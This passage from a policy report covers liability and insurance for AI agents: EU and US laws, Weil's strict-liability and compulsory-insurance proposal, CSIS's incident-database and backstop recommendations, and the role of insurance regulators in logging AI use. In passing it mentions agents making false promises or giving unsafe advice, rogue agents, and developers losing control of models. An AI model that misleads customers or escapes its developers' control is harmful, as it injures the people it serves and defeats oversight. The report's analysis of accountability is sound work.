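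The directive also covers only some losses, mainly death, injury, and damage to private property or personal data, so it wouldn't help passengers who lost a refund. The traveller who ate an unsafe meal could use it to sue the software firm that built the agent, but not the travel company, unless that company had made or substantially modified the agent. The travel company's traces would then be evidence in a lawsuit against its own supplier. CSIS is pessimistic about the reform and quotes Andrea Bertolini, a law professor in Pisa, who thinks it keeps the limits that made the 1985 version largely ineffective.

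The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to cover claims that a deployer was careless. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and presume fault if they refused. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in July 2025, and Riedenstein reports that the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision. Deployers' liability, and therefore the value of their logs in court, still varies from country to country.

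### American reporting laws and the SAFE AI Act

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require frontier AI developers to report safety incidents, publish safety frameworks and issue transparency reports. The dates and deadlines in the table come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) and CSIS.

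| Law | In force | Deadline for incident reports | Independent audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | Accounts differ |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | 72 hours | Yearly from 2028 |

Morrison Foerster calls Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, but CSIS says that New York requires audits too. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

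These laws come closest to having a public body collect reports. California's emergency services office must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. But the laws cover companies that build the most powerful models, and are aimed at incidents such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. An insurer can't use a handful of such reports to price coverage for a refund agent. SB 53 also does little to compensate victims. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that it isn't mainly about liability and that it limits penalties to $1 million.

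The federal SAFE AI Act would go further. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, describes safety frameworks, incident reporting and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The sponsors released a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. As of December 4, the bill was still a draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law.

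If that liability provision survived, the travel company's traces would become more useful to others. An injured traveller could sue the model's developer, which would want to show that the travel company's instructions caused the bad advice. The travel company's insurer would want to show that they did not. Both would need the traces, but only the travel company or its software supplier would have all of them.

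Another proposal, the AI LEAD Act, would treat AI systems as products. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the Act would bar developers from using contracts to limit their liability unreasonably. That could remove the $60,000 cap on what the travel company recovers from its model provider. However, a deployer might be liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. An insurer would then want to know who made each customer's agent and whether that supplier could pay.

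The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts doubt whether current law covers agents that act on their own. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, modelled on the insurance required for nuclear power. None of the state laws above requires AI companies to carry liability insurance, and Hashim and colleagues mention no such requirement in their account of the three main federal bills.

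### Weil's case for compulsory cover

The law professor Gabriel Weil has made the most developed argument for combining strict liability with compulsory insurance. In a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposed treating the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. Developers would be strictly liable for the harm it caused and would have to carry insurance in proportion to the harm their models could do. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), he argues again that lawmakers need to change the rules before AI companies will be held responsible for what their systems do.

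Weil adds punitive damages to address disasters too large for anyone to pay for. Suppose a model causes an accident that costs $100 million, and one in every 1,000 such accidents would instead have cost $1 trillion. No court could collect $1 trillion, so each time the smaller accident happens, the court adds 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion, to the damages. The developer then pays the expected cost of the disaster in advance, which gives it a reason to prevent the disaster.

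The one-in-1,000 estimate is the weak point. Nobody has observed the disaster, so a jury would have to choose between experts' estimates, and an estimate of one in 10,000 would reduce the extra damages to $100 million. Many American states also forbid insurers to pay punitive damages. Unless legislatures changed that rule, the developer would pay the largest part of the damages, and the insurer would have no reason to monitor for the disaster.

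A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI identifies a problem with requiring insurance alone. If gaps in the law, a safe harbour or weak enforcement keep companies from being held liable, their insurance no longer reflects the harm they cause. Weil's proposed package addresses this by including strict liability. But a legislature could pass the insurance requirement and drop the liability rule, since AI companies would probably oppose that rule more strongly.

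Limited insurance capacity is the other obstacle. Trout expects most insurers to refuse to cover more than about $500 million, so a law that required much more coverage could stop developers from releasing models until they had set up a mutual insurer. Release would then depend on how fast developers could raise money, which would be a strange way to decide which models are safe enough, even if some people would welcome the delay.

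None of this would produce much telemetry from deployers. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a model state law that makes frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm and exempts deployers. It keeps existing negligence law and voids contracts that force others to indemnify a frontier developer. Under such a law, a developer's insurer would want to see safety tests and internal controls, but the travel company's insurer would be in the same position as today.

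### The CSIS proposals

In September 2026 CSIS proposed a package of four recommendations that relies less on compulsion. One of the four is licensed verifiers, and Fathom, which paid for the work, promotes them.

CSIS proposes starting with an incident database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Companies could report routine incidents voluntarily and anonymously, with some protection from enforcement. A new law would require them to report severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure, and would shield those reports from discovery in lawsuits. Trout and colleagues want something similar, as do Schwarcz and Wolff, who disagree with them on most other points. Even a complete list of incidents would not show how much companies use their agents, so fifty false promises in a million conversations would look the same as fifty in ten thousand.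 Insurers would still need usage counts from another source. Companies can also report only the incidents that their own records reveal.

Under the second proposal, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, would set up a working group on AI exclusions. The group would recommend how broad an exclusion should be, map the gaps in cover across the country, and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's imposed a similar rule for cyber risks from 2020. CSIS admits that a deadline will produce some new exclusions. A small business might lose silent cover that would have paid a claim, in return for knowing whether its policy covers AI.

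The third is a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, which Congress would prepare now and bring in later. CSIS prefers a layered arrangement like the one used for nuclear power. It cites an outline by Trout and colleagues in which private insurers cover about the first $500 million and an industry pool covers further losses up to the low tens of billions. With a $20 billion pool, a $30 billion loss would cost private insurers $500 million, the pool $20 billion and the government $9.5 billion. If five developers split the pool's share equally, each would owe $4 billion even when a rival caused the accident, so they would have a strong interest in one another's safety records.

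The government layer would weaken that interest, because developers would pay nothing extra for losses above $20.5 billion. Trout and colleagues say that the American terrorism backstop works as a subsidy, and cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. Lawyers would also fight over what counts as an AI catastrophe. CSIS notes that the drug company Merck and its insurers disputed roughly $1.4 billion of losses from a 2017 cyberattack because the policies excluded acts of war. They settled in January 2024.

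Finally, CSIS wants governments to license independent verifiers and speed up work on the standards they would check against. Connecticut will start a voluntary pilot in July 2027 with up to five verifiers, whose findings will carry weight as evidence in civil lawsuits. Even a strict verifier's certificate describes only the system it examined. If the travel company gets a certificate in March and its model provider replaces the model in April, a court or an insurer would need a settings log to know whether the certificate still applied.

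CSIS argues that its package is worthwhile even if a private market for AI insurance develops unaided, as optimists expect. It reasons that the database and the standards would help that market grow faster, and that the backstop would cost nothing if no catastrophe triggered it. The first claim is persuasive, but the second is too favorable to the backstop, because a promise of public money can change how much risk companies take before any is spent.

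### What insurance regulators could control

Insurance regulators could shape a telemetry requirement without any new AI law, since they already supervise insurance contracts. American states can review many premiums and policy forms, but EU law generally bars governments from requiring advance approval of either.

American insurance premiums must be adequate and not excessive or unfairly discriminatory. An insurer that offers the travel company 25 percent off for sharing telemetry may have to explain why customers who share it cost less to insure, and ten claims a year are too few to prove that they do. Many states let insurers adjust a business's premium by judgment, often by up to 25 percent, so the discount might still be allowed. A regulator could permit it for three years if the insurer reports claims separately for customers who share data and those who don't. If every insurer in the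 market did so, their combined data could cover the 30,000 policies needed for a useful comparison.

Regulators could also refuse unfair wording. They might reject a clause that cancels cover over a single day of missing logs, or allow an insurer to refuse a claim only if missing logs made that claim harder to investigate. So far, state regulators have mostly approved what insurers asked for, including the AI exclusions. The NAIC can suggest common wording, but that wording binds insurers only in states that adopt it. Its 2023 bulletin on AI covers insurers' own use of AI, not their customers' systems.

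A large part of the AI market may fall outside these controls. Specialist insurers can sell unusual cover in the US surplus lines market, where states generally don't approve premiums or wording. Lloyd's does most of its direct American business there, and Lloyd's insurers back some of the new AI policies. Strict rules for ordinary insurers could push more AI cover into that market. Trout and colleagues recommend that the NAIC and the Council of Lloyd's, which oversees Lloyd's, encourage or require insurers to report overall figures on their AI cover, possibly including premiums and loss ratios. Those figures might also show whether business had moved to the surplus lines market.

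The state's most practical power may be to limit how insurers use the data. Just as California keeps driving data out of car insurance prices, a state could bar an insurer from using the travel company's AI logs to raise the company's premiums for cyber or employment cover. The company could ask for the same promise in its contract, but it couldn't check whether the insurer kept it, because it can't see how those premiums are calculated. A regulator can check by inspecting the insurer's files and pricing models.
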